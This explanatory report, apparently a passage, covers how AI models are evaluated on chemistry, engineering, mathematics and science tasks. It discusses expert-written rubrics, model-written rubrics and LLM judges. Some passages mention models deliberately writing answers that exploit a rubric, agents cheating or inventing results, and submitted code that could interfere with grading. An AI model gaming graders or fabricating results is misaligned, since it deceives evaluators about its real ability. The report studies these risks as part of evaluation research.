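The results from Xie and colleagues support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agent Codex, which wrote routes directly with GPT-5.6 Sol, completed a route for nearly all of the 190 targets, but only 32.1% passed the audit, compared with 73.7% for Retro*. Within ReTRACE, removing the software that suggests reactions cut Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 70.4% to 42.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.9% with specialised tools, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would plan alone.

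### How far chemists agree about strategy

If language models are better at strategy than at writing reactions, they may be more useful for judging routes than for writing them. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025) presents Synthegy, a system from the Swiss university EPFL that uses them as judges. A chemist describes the desired strategy in plain language, for example that a certain ring should form early. Conventional software generates many routes, and a language model reads each one as text, comments on its reactions and scores how well it fits the request.

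In one test, Bran and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, judge published syntheses of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. They gave it a description of one route's strategy, and it found the ring-forming reaction in question and scored the route 9 out of 10. It also had the best results of the models compared on routes of up to 50 reactions, but those results were far from ideal. The smallest model did no better than chance even on short routes.

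In a later double-blind test of Synthegy, 36 chemists provided 368 valid evaluations, which agreed with the system 71.2% of the time on average, according to EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step*. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the model's mistakes without knowing how often two chemists agree with each other. Synthegy also assesses only how well a route fits the strategy a chemist requests, so a route can fit perfectly and still be a poor choice if the strategy is unwise.

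Armstrong and colleagues compared SynthEx's routes to 70 natural products with routes that other researchers had published after the training cut-off of SynthEx's language model. For 47 of the products, SynthEx used much the same overall strategy as the published route. Ten chemists then rated the key steps from both sources for feasibility, strategic value, elegance and overall quality, without knowing which steps came from SynthEx. They made 1,040 ratings of 148 steps.

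The chemists' ratings showed a clear difference only in strategic value, where the published steps did slightly better. Armstrong and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen SynthEx step has a higher average rating than a randomly chosen published step, minus the chance of the reverse. Delta was −0.14 for strategic value (95% confidence interval −0.21 to −0.03) and −0.01 for feasibility. With no ties, a delta of −0.14 would mean that the published step is rated higher in 57% of such comparisons.

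When Armstrong and colleagues calculated delta for each chemist separately, the ten results had a standard deviation about one and a half times the gap in strategic value. One research group clearly preferred the published steps, while the other two showed almost no preference. *An Expert-Augmented Deep Learning Approach for Synthesis Route Evaluation* (2025) also notes that human experts are often inconsistent in judging routes.

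Strategy may still be measurable. Ten chemists together detected a small difference that a single chemist could easily have missed or reversed. Differences were also unusually hard to find because Armstrong and colleagues compared only routes with similar overall plans. Chemists might agree much more when comparing a route that joins two halves of a molecule with one that builds the same molecule one step after another. But a judge's scores for strategic value need to be compared with a panel's, because a judge that closely matches one chemist may only reflect that chemist's taste.

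A program can measure some parts of a route's strategy objectively. To test Synthegy, Bran and colleagues wrote scripts that find a ring-forming reaction in a route and give a higher score the earlier it occurs. A program can also count steps or find the longest linear sequence of reactions. Experts may still disagree about whether forming a ring early justifies an extra step, but these measurements make the disagreement explicit.

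### Engineering designs that run but don't fit together

Engineers can often simulate a design before building it, so evaluators can measure many things that a chemist would have to test in a laboratory. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a benchmark that uses simulation to grade 101 tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structures and electronic circuits. One task is to design a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Infinitely many controllers would be acceptable, so the evaluation program simulates the system and measures properties such as how fast it responds and how far it overshoots the target.

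Each task in EngDesign has a rubric worth 100 points, and the benchmark has 473 gradable items. A controller that is stable but misses some performance requirements might get 20 points. A simulation or script determines the score without a language-model judge. OpenAI's o3 did best in the original tests, passing 34.38% of attempts, but the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

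Partial credit of this kind mostly ranks designs that miss some requirement. A stable controller that responds too slowly gets more points than one that makes the tank overheat. Two controllers that meet every requirement would normally both get full marks, even if one is much easier to maintain. To reward the better one, the engineers who write the task have to make ease of maintenance a requirement and find a way to measure it.

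Designs with several parts need more than one check. In *MUSE*, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave models 106 descriptions of objects such as chairs, tables and card holders, along with each object's parts and how they should connect. For each object, the model had to write a program to create a three-dimensional design. Software then checked whether the program ran, whether the shapes were geometrically valid, whether the right parts were present, and whether they connected with the right joints and gaps. Finally, to check function, a judge that can read images used engineering drawings to assess whether the object had the structures it needed for its intended use and looked stable.

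GPT-6 Astra's program ran for 105 of the 106 designs, and 95 had valid geometry. The judge considered 92 suitable for their intended use, but only 61 met the benchmark's combined standard, so at least 31 designs looked usable in the drawings but failed another part of the standard. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had a wider gap between the number of designs that ran (81) and the number that met the combined standard (25).

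A judge is a poor choice for some of these checks. A small gap between a table leg and its socket may not show in a drawing, but a program can measure it from the design file. Dong and colleagues therefore reserved the judge for function, which is harder to measure. An older measure calculates how closely a shape matches a reference. It can give a good chair a low score because its shape is different, or give a high score to a chair whose parts don't fit together.

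### What a correct proof leaves open

The case for pass/fail checks is strongest in mathematics. In a formal proof, a person or a model writes each step in a language that a program can read, and the program accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. Li and colleagues contrast this with chemistry, where a proposed reaction can pass every check on its structure and still fail in the laboratory. Once a proof checker accepts a complete proof, no experiment can overturn it. People mainly still need to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

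Two correct proofs can differ in how much they explain. For example, there are at least two ways to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². One proof assumes that this is true for some *n* and adds the next odd number, 2*n* + 1. The total becomes *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². Since 1 = 1², the formula holds for every *n*. Another proof builds a square out of dots. It starts with one dot, adds 3 in an L shape to make a 2-by-2 square, then adds 5 to make a 3-by-3 square, and so on. Each L contains the next odd number of dots and completes the next square. Many readers find that the dots show why squares appear, but a proof checker would accept formal versions of both proofs.

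In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists make a similar distinction about research. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark.

Solving a famous problem used to be a fairly good proxy for producing ideas that other mathematicians could use, because the solution often required them. A very long machine-written proof could settle the same problem without giving readers any such ideas. How much this matters depends on why someone wants the proof. An engineer who needs a theorem to show that a program is safe may only care that it is true, so a proof that passes the checker is enough. Evaluators who want to reward explanation would have to ask mathematicians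 how much they learned from a proof, and the answers could vary from reader to reader, much as the chemists' ratings of strategy did.

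## How experts write a rubric

A rubric has to describe quality clearly enough for a judge to recognise it in answers the rubric's writer has never seen. Many technical benchmarks rely on experts to write these descriptions, which is slow work. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) estimate that each of the 820 problems in *GIM*, a reasoning benchmark from Meta, took about 11 hours to create, including the reference answer, the reviews and, for most problems, a rubric.

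### From a solved task to a list of criteria

The expert usually starts by solving the task, because it is hard to say what a good answer contains without working one out. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) goes further and includes only tasks based on research that the task writers had already done. Each task asks an AI agent to carry out a physics project and write a paper about it. The 42 physicists who wrote the 56 tasks had spent an average of about 270 days on each project, which gave them ample time to learn where it can go wrong.

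Next, the expert lists what a good answer should show, including the result and the important steps, reasons and caveats. The expert splits this list into criteria that each cover one thing, weights them, and marks any must-have and negative criteria. Colleagues then test the rubric, and the expert revises it.

OpenAI's *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, follows much of this process on a large scale. It has 750 research tasks in biology and drug development, with 19,020 criteria, or about 25 per task. The 173 writers all had a doctorate and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry.

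One task provides data on which genes are active at many small spots across a slice of a cervical tumour. The model must sort the spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising drugs that target molecules on the tumour cells. The published rubric has 18 criteria worth 76 points. An answer gets 10 points for identifying two of the groups as tumour, another 10 for noticing that no group consists of immune cells, and 2 for finding that 90–100% of the tumour spots contain a molecule called F3. The rubric's writer gave a range because careful analysts may get slightly different numbers.

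Reviewers checked that each question asked for everything its rubric required, that a grader could decide every criterion objectively, and that the science was correct. Accepted tasks went through an average of six automated review cycles and at least two rounds of expert review. Each task needed either a verifiable answer or agreement from at least 90% of the experts consulted. That rule makes grading fairer, but it probably excludes some of the most open-ended questions, such as strategy choices that chemists disagree about.

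Another 453 experts, who hadn't written any of the tasks, then rated them, and 98.1% agreed that the tasks tested and graded the right skills. This is good evidence that specialists find the criteria sensible, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are complete, because a reviewer can easily approve a list without noticing what is missing.

Trying a rubric on real answers can reveal faults that are hard to spot by reading it. In FrontierPhysics, the writer has leading agents attempt the task at least three times and studies how they fail. A second physicist then looks for bad solutions that passed and good ones that failed. Common problems were ambiguous instructions and numerical limits so tight that a correct physical model failed. FrontierPhysics accepted only 56 of 182 submitted tasks. GIM's writers tried their rubrics with several judges and rewrote criteria when the judges repeatedly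 reported low confidence in them. The three-expert audits in SWE Atlas served a similar purpose.

LifeSciBench was difficult for the models that OpenAI tested in June 2026. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points.

| Model | Average share of points | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
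| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for life sciences research (OpenAI, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*), passed only 14.8% of the tasks that required a numerical answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), stricter grading may partly explain this low pass rate, since a small difference in calculation or formatting can push an answer below the threshold.

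OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has the newest scores, from September. It lists 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't specify whether these are average scores or pass rates. The newer models are only slightly ahead of GPT-Rosalind if these are average scores, but progress has been fast if they are pass rates. The results may also come from a different version of the benchmark, so we can't tell from them how much models have improved.

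### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose an engineer writes a rubric for the buffer task and begins with "The agent moves the buffer cleanly into a shared package." One judge might take "cleanly" to mean that no old code remains, while another might take it to mean that the new code is easy to read. The criterion also combines several requirements, so it's unclear what to do with a change that meets only some of them. The engineer could replace it with five criteria:

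| Criterion | Type |
|---|---|
| The buffer's code is in a package that other parts of the program can import. | Must-have |
| The original file uses the shared buffer. | Must-have |
| The original file no longer contains its own copy of the buffer. | Must-have |
| The change alters code that has nothing to do with the buffer. | Negative |
| A comment explains how to use the shared buffer. | Optional, 1 point |

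A judge can check each of these criteria by reading the change. None of them specifies a package or folder, because the task leaves those choices to the agent. A colleague could test the rubric on the three changes described earlier. Only the change that left the old copy in place should fail a must-have criterion. If the bufpool change also failed one, that criterion would be too narrow.

### Yes/no answers or graded scales

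Yes/no criteria work well when a requirement is either met or not, as with deleting the old buffer. Other qualities come in degrees. A paper can explain its method well, badly or not at all, and a yes/no criterion has to set a cutoff somewhere in that range. A graded scale records more of these differences, but the rubric's writer has to describe what each level means. These descriptions are called anchors.

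*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses scales from 0 to 10 for eight dimensions, including scientific accuracy and communication. Nine models each carried out 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI service, and three judges scored the work. A score of 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

The judges largely agreed on the order of the models but not on how good the work was. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models averaged at least 8. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest combined average, 8.04, but its 95% interval runs from 7.80 to 8.23, so even the combined scores don't show whether it met the standard of 8. Two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

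The wording of the anchor may be part of the problem. A judge has to imagine what a scientist would accept, and two judges can have different ideas of a minor edit, although tying the number to a practical decision does make an 8 easier to interpret than an unexplained "good". K-Bench has no human baseline to show which judge is closest to real scientists. The scales were more useful for comparing parts of the work. Scientific accuracy averaged 6.22 and communication 7.33, and every model scored lower on accuracy than on communication.

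FrontierPhysics uses both formats. Requirements essential to the science are yes/no criteria called blockers, which are the same as must-have criteria. Other qualities get 0 if they are absent or wrong, 1 if they are partly there and 2 if they are complete, and the task's writer defines these levels separately for each criterion. For a criterion about uncertainty, a physicist might give 0 to a paper that reports no error bars, 1 to a paper that reports them without saying where they come from, and 2 to a paper that also explains the calculation. With these definitions, a judge has much less to interpret than when choosing between a 7 and an 8, but writing them for every criterion takes extra work.

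### General and task-specific criteria

K-Bench applies the same eight dimensions to every request. Brueckner and colleagues chose general criteria because they drew the requests at random from real use and couldn't write a rubric for each one in advance. General criteria also make it easy to compare results across tasks, but they require the judge to supply most of the technical knowledge. A criterion such as "the analysis uses appropriate methods" is little help if the judge can't identify which methods are appropriate.

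In FrontierPhysics, the general criteria cover behaviour that matters in any research project: whether the agent cheated, invented results, reviewed the literature properly, checked its findings and supported its claims with evidence. The task-specific criteria come from the physicist who did the original project. They may cover whether the agent found a key idea, used an important earlier paper correctly or took account of what a real experiment can do.

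This division of labour is sensible because inventing data is wrong in every branch of physics, so there is little reason to write that criterion 56 times, whereas it may take a specialist to know that a common approximation fails for a particular material. An agent passes only if it meets all the blockers and produces numerical results that a program accepts. The most successful of the 26 model configurations passed only 46 of its 168 attempts.

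### Common faults and their repairs

GIM's guidelines require each criterion to be atomic, meaning it checks a single thing, and self-contained, meaning a judge can apply it without seeing the reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB" is not self-contained, because a judge with no value to compare against could accept any number. Changing it to "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" fixes this. The criteria should also cover everything that matters without overlapping.

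These rules are hard to follow, even for experts with several rounds of review. In the LifeSciBench cancer task, one 6-point criterion requires the answer to suggest a particular drug, connect it to a molecule called NECTIN4 and acknowledge that the drug isn't yet an established treatment for cervical cancer. If an answer makes the right suggestion but leaves out the caveat, the judge has to decide whether to give 6 points or none. Splitting the criterion would let the judge score the suggestion and the caveat separately.

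The same rubric has overlapping criteria. It gives 3 points for naming NECTIN4 as a potential target and 5 for naming it as a potential target for this patient, in addition to the 6 for the drug. It also gives many points for other targets, although the question asks for only one or two therapies. An answer that gets the whole analysis right but mentions only NECTIN4 and recommends only its drug, as the question allows, can earn at most 47 of the 76 points (62%), which is below the pass mark.

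A rubric can also let good style make up for a fatal flaw. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026), an Amazon study of general rubrics, gives the example of a shop that accepts returns of electronics for 30 days. A judge told to look for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days. One fix is to cap the score, for example at 3 out of 10, for any answer with the wrong return period. In a task-specific rubric, making the correct period a must-have criterion has a similar effect.

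Roy and colleagues check whether each criterion measures one behaviour, has consistent scoring conditions, depends only on material the judge can see, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies. Their other fixes include replacing abstract words with things a judge can observe and stating what the judge should not reward.

To test the repairs, they had one model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. With the original rubrics, 46.4% of these answers got a high score and a second model confirmed that they were exploits. The repairs lowered this rate to 36.0%. Agreement between judges hardly changed, falling from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The exact exploit rates are uncertain because, in a calibration test, a majority of human annotators confirmed only 72.7%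 of the exploits that the second model reported.

Well-written criteria can still measure the wrong thing. Roy and colleagues also tested how often judges using different rubrics picked the answer that people preferred. Their first set of criteria passed an average of 4.2 of the five checks, and judges using it were right 65.0% of the time. Rubrics from an older method, AutoRule, passed only 2.1 checks on average, but judges using them were right 68.2% of the time. When Roy and colleagues kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, accuracy rose to 68.6%, even though the new set passed fewer checks. These were mostly everyday chatbot answers, and people's preferences are an imperfect standard for technical work, but the result shows why experts need to test a rubric on good and bad answers as well as edit its wording.

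### Rubrics written by models

A language model can write a rubric in minutes. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tested model-written rubrics on SWE-bench Verified in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. An agent explored each project's code as it stood before the fix and wrote a rubric, typically with about 10 yes/no criteria. It was told how many lines the original fix had changed but had no access to the fix itself. A judge then applied the criteria to the text of each patch without running it.

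A rubric cost about $0.25, and each use cost about half a cent. At $50 an hour, GIM's 11 hours of expert work per problem would cost $550. That figure also covers writing and reviewing the problem, but it is still far more than $0.25.

Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems and compared the scores with the benchmark's test results. When they compared a passing and a failing patch for the same task, the passing patch had the higher rubric score 82.6% of the time on average, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Every passing patch scored higher than every failing one on 27% of tasks, while the scores did no better than chance on 9%.

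Some of the disagreements favour the rubrics. In one Django task, the program crashed when a user entered an out-of-range year. Nine patches handled the error reasonably and got full marks from the judge, but failed because the test required a particular return value that the issue never mentioned. In another task, a patch passed the tests but broke a way of sorting results that the tests didn't cover, and one of the model's criteria caught it.

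That second rubric also had a serious fault, because some of its other criteria prescribed the method used in the original fix. These criteria contributed to the patch's score of only 0.083 out of 1. Across the benchmark, the original human fixes averaged 0.81, and 9.4% scored below 0.5. Unnecessary criteria probably explain some of these low scores, but mistakes by the judge or real weaknesses in the fixes could also be responsible.

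The rubrics were also inconsistent. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with the same rubric. A developer comparing two patches should therefore use the same rubric for both. This inconsistency matters less for comparisons of systems over many tasks, because separately generated sets of rubrics were about equally good at distinguishing passing patches from failing ones.

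Software may be unusually well suited to model-written rubrics, because the agent could read the whole project and the issue described what was wrong. In research, important requirements may depend on experience that isn't in the task materials. Reviewers for FrontierPhysics look for insights that only someone who has done the research would have, and reject uninformative criteria, which they consider typical of AI-written rubrics. Gerek and colleagues didn't compare their rubrics with expert-written ones, so their study doesn't show how much quality the cheaper rubrics lose.

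Evaluators could have a model draft the rubric and an expert correct it. Gerek and colleagues cite an earlier study of software patches in which a judge agreed with human raters less often when it used a model's unedited rubric than when it used one that developers had revised. The human raters had also used the revised rubric, which may explain some of the difference. When editing a draft, an expert can easily overlook a requirement that the model left out. An expert who solves the task and lists the requirements before reading the draft is more likely to notice the omission, but saves less time.

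## How the judge applies the rubric

To grade an answer, a program puts the task, the rubric and the answer into a prompt, sends it to the judge and reads a score from the reply. Small choices in this process can change the score. OpenAI published the full instructions for one judge with its benchmark FrontierScience, so readers can follow a grading call from start to finish.

### A single grading call

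*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has two parts. The Olympiad part has 100 public problems with short answers, such as a number or a formula. The Research part has 60 public tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Forty-five scientists wrote research tasks from their own fields, each meant to take at least three to five hours. Every research task has a rubric worth 10 points. No program checks any part of a research answer, as You and colleagues note in a comparison of science benchmarks, so the grade depends entirely on the rubric and the judge.

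One chemistry task is about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules used as dyes. The answer must explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the ring affects the molecule, and how chemists can make such changes. On one rubric item, an answer gets a full point for explaining that traditional methods form the whole ring in one step, which leaves little control over those atoms. An answer that mentions limits of these methods without this detail gets half a point.

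To grade an answer, the program fills a template with the task, the whole rubric and the answer. The judge, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, doesn't receive the expert's own solution. Under the template's instructions, it must grade strictly but fairly and use only the rubric. It must explain its reasoning on each item in turn, add up the points and write the total after the word "VERDICT" on the last line, which is the only line the program then needs to read. A total of 7 or more is a pass.

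OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes a marked sample answer to the phthalocyanine task. The answer gets the full point for the limits of traditional methods, half a point for describing basic patterns in the magnetic signals without clearly connecting them to the molecule's electrons, and nothing for the reaction that builds the new ring.

A small weakness of this format is that the judge adds up the points itself. If the items add up to 6.5 and the judge writes 7, a failing answer passes. Evaluators can avoid this by having the judge report the points for each item and letting the program add them.

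### When the judge disagrees with the rubric

The template requires the judge, GPT-5, to treat the rubric as the "gold standard" and grade accordingly, even if it finds an answer correct and the rubric wrong.

GPT-5, the judge, is told to grade by the rubric rather than by its own opinion of the right answer. Its opinion would often be a poor guide, because it passed only 25% of the research tasks when OpenAI released the benchmark. Checking whether an answer contains a particular equation is much easier than deriving the equation. The instruction also keeps the standard the same for every answer and leaves the scientific decisions with experts.

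When a judge is instructed to follow the rubric as written, any mistake in the rubric carries over into the scores. If the rubric has a plus sign where an equation needs a minus, a correct answer loses the point and an answer with the same mistake earns it. A sound method that the rubric's writer didn't think of may also lose points, while a false statement that no rubric item covers goes unpenalized. Wrongly deducted points matter more as models improve, because a strong model is more likely to be right when it disagrees with the rubric. Evaluators could keep the instruction but ask the judge to report suspected rubric errors separately for an expert to review.

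Wang and colleagues required that a human's and a model's grades for the same answer differ by no more than half a point overall. This is a useful check that the judge applies the rubric as a person would, but it can't reveal a wrong equation in the rubric, because the human grader uses the same rubric.

### Scores since the launch

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 had the highest scores, with 77% on the Olympiad problems and 25% on the research tasks. The research score was an average over 30 trials. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason raised the research score from 18% to 25%.

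Scores have risen a lot since then. In April, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported 38% on the research tasks for a mode that runs several agents in parallel. The newest results, from August, are in *Apodex 1.1* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Flash and the single-agent version of Apodex 1.1 both scored 55.0%, while a team of Apodex 1.1 agents scored 63.3%. Models released since August may well do better.

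These scores aren't strictly comparable. The models in the launch tests couldn't browse the web, but Apodex 1.1 used tools. The difference between 55.0% and 63.3% is only five of the 60 tasks. The tasks and rubrics are also public, so a newer model could have seen them in training. OpenAI has kept other tasks private to help detect this.

### One call or one call per criterion

The judge in FrontierScience receives the whole rubric at once, while the judge in SWE Atlas receives one criterion per call. Splitting the rubric is common advice. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends it because a judge that considers several criteria together may confuse them, or let a good impression on one raise its verdict on another. Separate verdicts also show which criteria the judge applies unreliably.

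Grading each criterion in a separate call takes many more calls. LifeSciBench has 19,020 criteria for 750 tasks, so grading one model's answers this way would take 19,020 calls instead of 750, and each call would have to include the answer again.

The RAND study by Dev and colleagues tested whether more elaborate grading is worth it. They compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a score in one call.
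- **List of items:** the judge gives 0 or 1 for one item per call, and a program adds the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks a general rubric into smaller criteria, and a program chooses their weights using practice answers written by a model.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software called DSPy tries different instructions and keeps those that work best on model-written practice answers.

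Dev and colleagues used four sets of answers that people had already graded: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. Five models served as judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each answer, they took the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human score and divided it by the length of the scale. On the DNA task's scale from 0 to 6, an average error of 0.05 means the judge is off by 0.3 points on average.

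The table gives the errors for GPT-4.1. The splitting method was criteria decomposition for the essays and harmful requests, and the list of items for the other two.

| Answers | Single rubric | Split | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology questions | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
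| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The single rubric had the lowest error on three of the four sets and almost matched the best method on the essays. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On the biology questions, for example, the 95% intervals overlap, at 0.086 to 0.163 for the single rubric and 0.096 to 0.201 for the list of items. But the more elaborate methods clearly didn't help GPT-4.1, and some made its grading far worse. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts were fitted to practice answers that weren't similar enough to the real ones.

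The study's main result is a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points with the single rubric. This measures the benefit of a better judge model rather than of the rubric, because the weaker models in the comparison also used a single rubric. The evidence on grading methods comes from comparisons within one model, as in the table.

The results also don't refute the advice to split a rubric, because the two splitting methods are quite different. In criteria decomposition, a model writes new criteria from a general description of quality, and these may not match what the human graders valued. This method did badly on the harmful requests with every judge. With the list of items, an expert has already written separate criteria and the program only changes how many the judge sees at once, which is much closer to what SWE Atlas does.

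The effect of using a list of items depended on the judge. On the biology questions, the list lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and slightly lowered the errors of the two small GPT models, but it slightly raised those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Longer lists seemed to work better, though very few questions had one. On the DNA orders, all five judges did worse with the list than with the single rubric.

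Splitting the rubric is therefore most likely to help when the judge is a small model, the rubric is long and each item makes sense without the others. It may also be worth the extra calls when a developer needs to know exactly which requirement an answer failed. A single call makes more sense for a capable judge with a short rubric, or when the grade depends on how the parts of an answer fit together, as in an essay.

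Dev and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so their results may not apply to today's judges. FrontierScience's judge is a reasoning model that considers each rubric item separately within one call. This could give much of the benefit of splitting the rubric across calls, with fewer calls, but the RAND study by Dev and colleagues can't show whether it does.

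### Autorubric

Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric is open-source software that runs the split version of the process. The user supplies a task, a rubric and some answers. For each answer, the program calls each judge once per criterion, so grading one buffer change with three judges and the five criteria from the earlier example takes 15 calls.

Each judge returns one of three verdicts (met, unmet or cannot assess) with a reason of one or two sentences. The program then combines the verdicts on each criterion, usually by majority vote, though the user can choose another rule. For a must-have criterion, the user might require a verdict of "met" from every judge. For a negative criterion about a dangerous fault, one judge's report of the fault might be enough to count it against the answer.

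The third verdict is useful because a judge that has to answer yes or no may guess when, for example, it sees only part of the buffer change and can't tell whether the old copy is gone. The user decides in advance how the program handles a criterion the judge can't assess. If an answer meets four of five equally weighted criteria and the judge can't assess the fifth, the score is 100% if the program skips the fifth and 80% if it counts it as zero. For a must-have criterion, it would be safer to show the judge the missing file.

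Autorubric can also show the judge a few graded answers as examples. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on university chemistry exams, where human graders had marked students' answers against yes/no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts matched 78.0% of the 819 human decisions without examples and 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. An older, much smaller model that other researchers had trained on graded answers from the same exams reached 86.8%, so a general-purpose judge isn't always the best choice when many graded answers are available.

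### Repeated votes and mixed panels

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, so evaluators sometimes run it several times and take a majority vote. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. But a model that misapplies a criterion will probably misapply it every time, in which case voting won't correct the error.

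Rao and Callison-Burch found little benefit from repeated votes. They tested three judges on chatbot conversations, with six criteria for each. Using three or five votes raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. LLaMA-3.1-8B gained 2.1 to 5.4 points but was still hardly better than chance. Each setting was run only once, so some of these changes may be noise. A language model also wrote the verdicts that were treated as correct, so the test is a weak guide to agreement with experts.

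A panel of different models should help more, since its members are less likely to share the same mistakes, but it works badly if some members are poor judges. In the same test, Gemini 3 Flash alone matched 60.4% of the reference verdicts, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and LLaMA-3.1-8B 19.4%. A majority vote of the three matched 57.1%, slightly less than Gemini alone, but the panel's overall scores for each conversation were slightly closer to the reference scores than Gemini's.

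Capable judges can also differ in how strict they are. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 expert-written criteria to reports from three AI research systems. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but OpenAI's system scored 62.0% with Claude and 77.1% with Gemini. An evaluator who switched judges between two model releases could mistake a difference like this for 15 points of progress. A panel of judges makes the score less dependent on one model, but the evaluator still has to keep the same panel throughout.

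Another reason to mix judges is that a model may favour work from its own family. The research institute Ai2 (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 leads one category of its AstaBench benchmark, which a Claude model judges. FrontierScience has a similar problem, since GPT-5 graded its own answers and those of other OpenAI models. Both leads may be real, but a judge from another company would make them more convincing.

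*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) uses a panel of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic to grade 792 records of agents' work, and averages the scores they give. These averages help explain where the agents went wrong, but a program determines the official result by checking the final answer.

### Reading the work or checking it

FrontierScience's judge reads only text, which suits tasks whose whole answer is a written argument. But if an agent reports that its analysis found a 12% effect, the judge needs access to the agent's files to check whether the agent ran the analysis.

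In K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues tell the judge to compare claims with the output files where possible, for example by checking that a number in the answer also appears in the results. The judge must grade only what the agent delivered. Under the rubric, "a plan to do an analysis is not an analysis," and a script the agent never ran has no results.

A matching number could still be wrong if the agent made a mistake in the calculation that produced it. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a judge that also recalculates important quantities and tries to reproduce the results from the submitted files. The test compared three research platforms on 20 tasks. The judge, Grok 4.5, first turned each task into a checklist, then applied the same checklist to all three platforms. Platforms received no credit for work they described but didn't document. However, Grok 4.5 was the only judge, it graded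 each submission only once, and it could identify from the files which platform had done the work.

Letting the judge run code makes grading slower and adds new ways for it to fail. A correct program may crash because the judge's computer lacks software it needs, and the submitted code could interfere with the grading. Apodex 1.1's training tasks guard against interference by running the scoring separately, where the agent can't change it. When a check is the same for every answer, an ordinary program is usually the better tool. A judge that can run code is more useful when each answer needs a different check, such as recalculating whichever figure a report relies on most.

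### Scoring an answer or choosing the better one

When no one has written a rubric, it may be easier for a judge to choose between two answers than to score each separately. *SciNav* (2026) compared these approaches in an agent that solves scientific coding tasks by trying several possible solutions and deciding which to develop further. With GPT-4o, the agent solved 15.2% of the tasks when it picked solutions at random, 16.2% when a judge scored each one without a rubric, and 18.6% when the judge compared them in pairs.

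Scoring with a rubric that described the correct steps for each task gave the best results. This method had an unfair advantage, because the rubric partly revealed the answer, and an agent working on a new scientific problem wouldn't have one. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the differences are small. Still, the results suggest that a good task-specific rubric is worth using when one exists, and that pairwise comparison is a reasonable substitute otherwise.

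A relative verdict is enough for SciNav's agent, which only has to choose which solution to continue with, but not for a developer deciding whether to accept a code change. Rubric scores also make it easier to add a new model to a benchmark, because evaluators can grade its answers with the existing rubric and judge, whereas pairwise comparison requires new matches against answers from the older models.

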